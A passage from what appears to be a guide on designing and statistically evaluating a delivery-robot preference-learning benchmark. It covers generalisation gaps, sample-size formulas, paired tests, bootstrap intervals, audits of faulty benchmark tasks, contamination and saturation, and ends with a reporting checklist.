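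The gap alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because it would also be near zero if the models had learned a general skill equally well from either set of questions. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may be poor at memorising, since in these experiments it rewarded only correct final answers.

Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence from three further tests. In the first, they trained five models, each on one level of difficulty. The models had nearly equal average scores, but those trained on easy problems did much worse on hard ones. In the second, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2,000 similar problems. It gained 7.25 percentage points on the test problems closest to these but lost 2.5 on the most distant. That loss is only two problems, since each test set had 80, but the gains shrank steadily with distance. In the third, they changed a rule in each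 problem, such as the order of operations. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and in one example the model ignored the new rule and applied the usual one.

Designers should therefore report the delivery robot's regret separately for each kind and size of change. The owner who minds carpet but not wet floor serves the same purpose as the altered maths rule, since a robot that relies on what owners usually want will fail. Designers can also measure the gap directly by training a copy of each method on the test families. If the copy does no better than the original and both have low regret, the test families are probably too easy or too similar to the other families.

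### How many tasks and runs

The number of tasks determines how small a difference a benchmark can detect. For two methods with success rates p₁ and p₂, tested on separate tasks, each method needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called power, to 80%. With these values, the formula gives about 1,250 independent tasks per method to tell 70% from 75%.

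Testing both methods on the same tasks usually requires far fewer tasks than testing them on separate sets. If only the better method succeeds on 10% of tasks, only the worse one succeeds on 5%, and their results agree on the rest, about 460 tasks are enough to detect the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Even with pairing, a very small test can detect only large differences. With 48 tasks, a method that wins every task on which the two differ still needs six such wins, a lead of 12.5 percentage points, for a significant result.

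Buildings in the same family are not independent. If the differences between two methods have a correlation of 0.2 within a family, four buildings from one family provide as much information as 2.5 independent ones. The requirement of 460 independent tasks then rises to about 740 buildings from 185 families, which the 200 test families cover. With 40 buildings per family, the same precision would take about 4,000 buildings. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

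Repeating each task reduces variance less than adding tasks does. In Miller's example, where results are yes-or-no and difficulty is evenly spread, a second attempt at every task reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited attempts reduce it by two-thirds.

Results also differ between training runs with different random seeds. Suppose eight runs have average regrets of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9. The mean is 2 and the median is 1. The interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, is 1.25. According to *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the interquartile mean limits the effect of outliers and loses less statistical power than the median. But the owner would care about the run with a regret of 9, so a paper should report the worst run as well. The interquartile mean suits averages of runs better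 than single yes-or-no tasks, because at a success rate of 80%, dropping the lowest quarter of the tasks would remove every failure and give a score of 100%.

Confidence intervals can be computed with a bootstrap. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) repeatedly resamples runs with replacement within each task, recomputes the overall score each time and reports the middle 95% of the values. With only three runs, these intervals are too narrow. The procedure also treats the tasks as fixed, so a claim about new buildings requires resampling whole families too. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a game development benchmark, resampled its tasks 100,000 times and found a stable leading group but no firm order within it.

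Simulated owners and judges add uncertainty that more tasks can't remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored the choice of judge model and prompt were 53% to 70% too small. If changing the language model that plays the owner typically shifts the gap between two methods by 3 points, a benchmark that uses only one such model has at least 3 points of uncertainty in that gap, however many buildings it includes.

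When a benchmark compares many methods, some differences will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine language models on 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. A paired test might have found some of them significant, but it needs each model's answers to individual questions, which were not public.

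Designers can check the whole procedure by entering the same method twice under different names, along with a deliberately weakened copy. The two identical entries should usually show no significant difference, and the weakened copy should do worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses similar controls.

If a full test of every method is too expensive, organisers can use successive halving, which gives each method a small test, drops the worse half and tests the rest further. In simulations by Srinivasan and Menzies on programming tasks, this strategy found an affordable agent at least 80% of the time that was statistically indistinguishable from the best one, for 6.6% of the full cost. Its advantage over other strategies was smaller when the aim was to find the exact best agent.

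### Faults that audits have found

Published benchmarks often contain faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. These tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. All the frontier models tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, a sign that they had seen test material during training (contamination).

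OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because the tests checked too little. Other broken tasks left out information that the tests required. Such gaps are legitimate in an ambiguity benchmark, provided that the designers have recorded them and the owner can answer questions about them.

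*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 42.2% of those on safety and alignment. The reliability of these figures depends on the agent's accuracy. In a check on one benchmark, the agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed independently, and 58% of its findings matched that list. Some of the other findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

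Audits can also have bugs. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check of whether question format affects scores. On two benchmarks, the format changes never reached the text the scorer used, so the check could only find that format made no difference.

Correcting faults in a benchmark can change how methods rank. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of translation from English into database queries, in which correcting the questions and reference queries changed the ranking.

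Preference benchmarks have wrong labels too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models and flagged items on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the official label. These included 21% of the precise instruction following items in RewardBench 2 and 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench. Excluding subjective cases, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the labels wrong among the 200 most suspicious items from all seven benchmarks studied. Strong models can share a mistake, however, so people should review flagged items before changing the labels.

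The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. It scored highly on RewardBench 2 but came last in the PMDC ranking. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which from its answers alone.

In the delivery-robot benchmark, a program computes the better route from the intended reward, so route labels are easy to check. The instructions are more likely to be faulty than the labels. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to show that each task is possible, and the full-information baseline can do this. People should also review any task that strong methods fail and weak ones pass.

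Generating new floor plans and instructions for each round of testing limits contamination. Keeping a fixed test set private may not be enough to keep it useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that they could no longer reliably separate the top five models. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, though the sample included only four private benchmarks. Older benchmarks and those with fewer test items tended to be more saturated. The figure of 29 depends on how the paper estimated measurement error. When the estimate used the full number of test items instead of its square root, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little.

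Designers should decide in advance when to add harder families, for example once the top five methods are statistically indistinguishable. Keeping some old families in each new version lets researchers compare results over time.

Tuning on the test buildings inflates scores even if no answers leak. If a developer tries 20 equally good settings and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 3.7 points better than it is. Separate tuning families prevent this if only the organisers can run the final test. Every method, including the baselines, should get the same tuning allowance. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses similar safeguards for research agents. The agents can't see the test set, a separate agent computes the scores, and one baseline measures how much tuning alone can achieve.

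Developers can also build a method around a benchmark's published assumptions, for instance that every ambiguous instruction has exactly two readings. Organisers can keep some types of owner, ambiguity and building change secret until the final test and report results on these types separately.

### What a paper should report

- Regret and normalised regret in familiar and new families, by kind of change, with the worst case as well as the average.
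- Performance at each budget, including the result with no answers.
- The number of comparisons, clarifying questions and skipped queries, the time each took, and the computing cost with raw counts.
- Results on the clear and ambiguous versions of the instructions, with the rates of needless and missed questions.
- Results for every baseline under the same budget.
- Results for each simulated owner and for people, and whether the methods' ranking was the same with both.
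- The number of families, buildings and training runs, with paired differences, confidence intervals and any correction for multiple comparisons.
- The weights or prices behind any combined score, and the range over which the winner stays the same.
- All answers and data used for pretraining and tuning, the number of settings tried, and any known overlap with the test material.
- The benchmark version, the faults found in it, and the ranking before and after removing faulty tasks.
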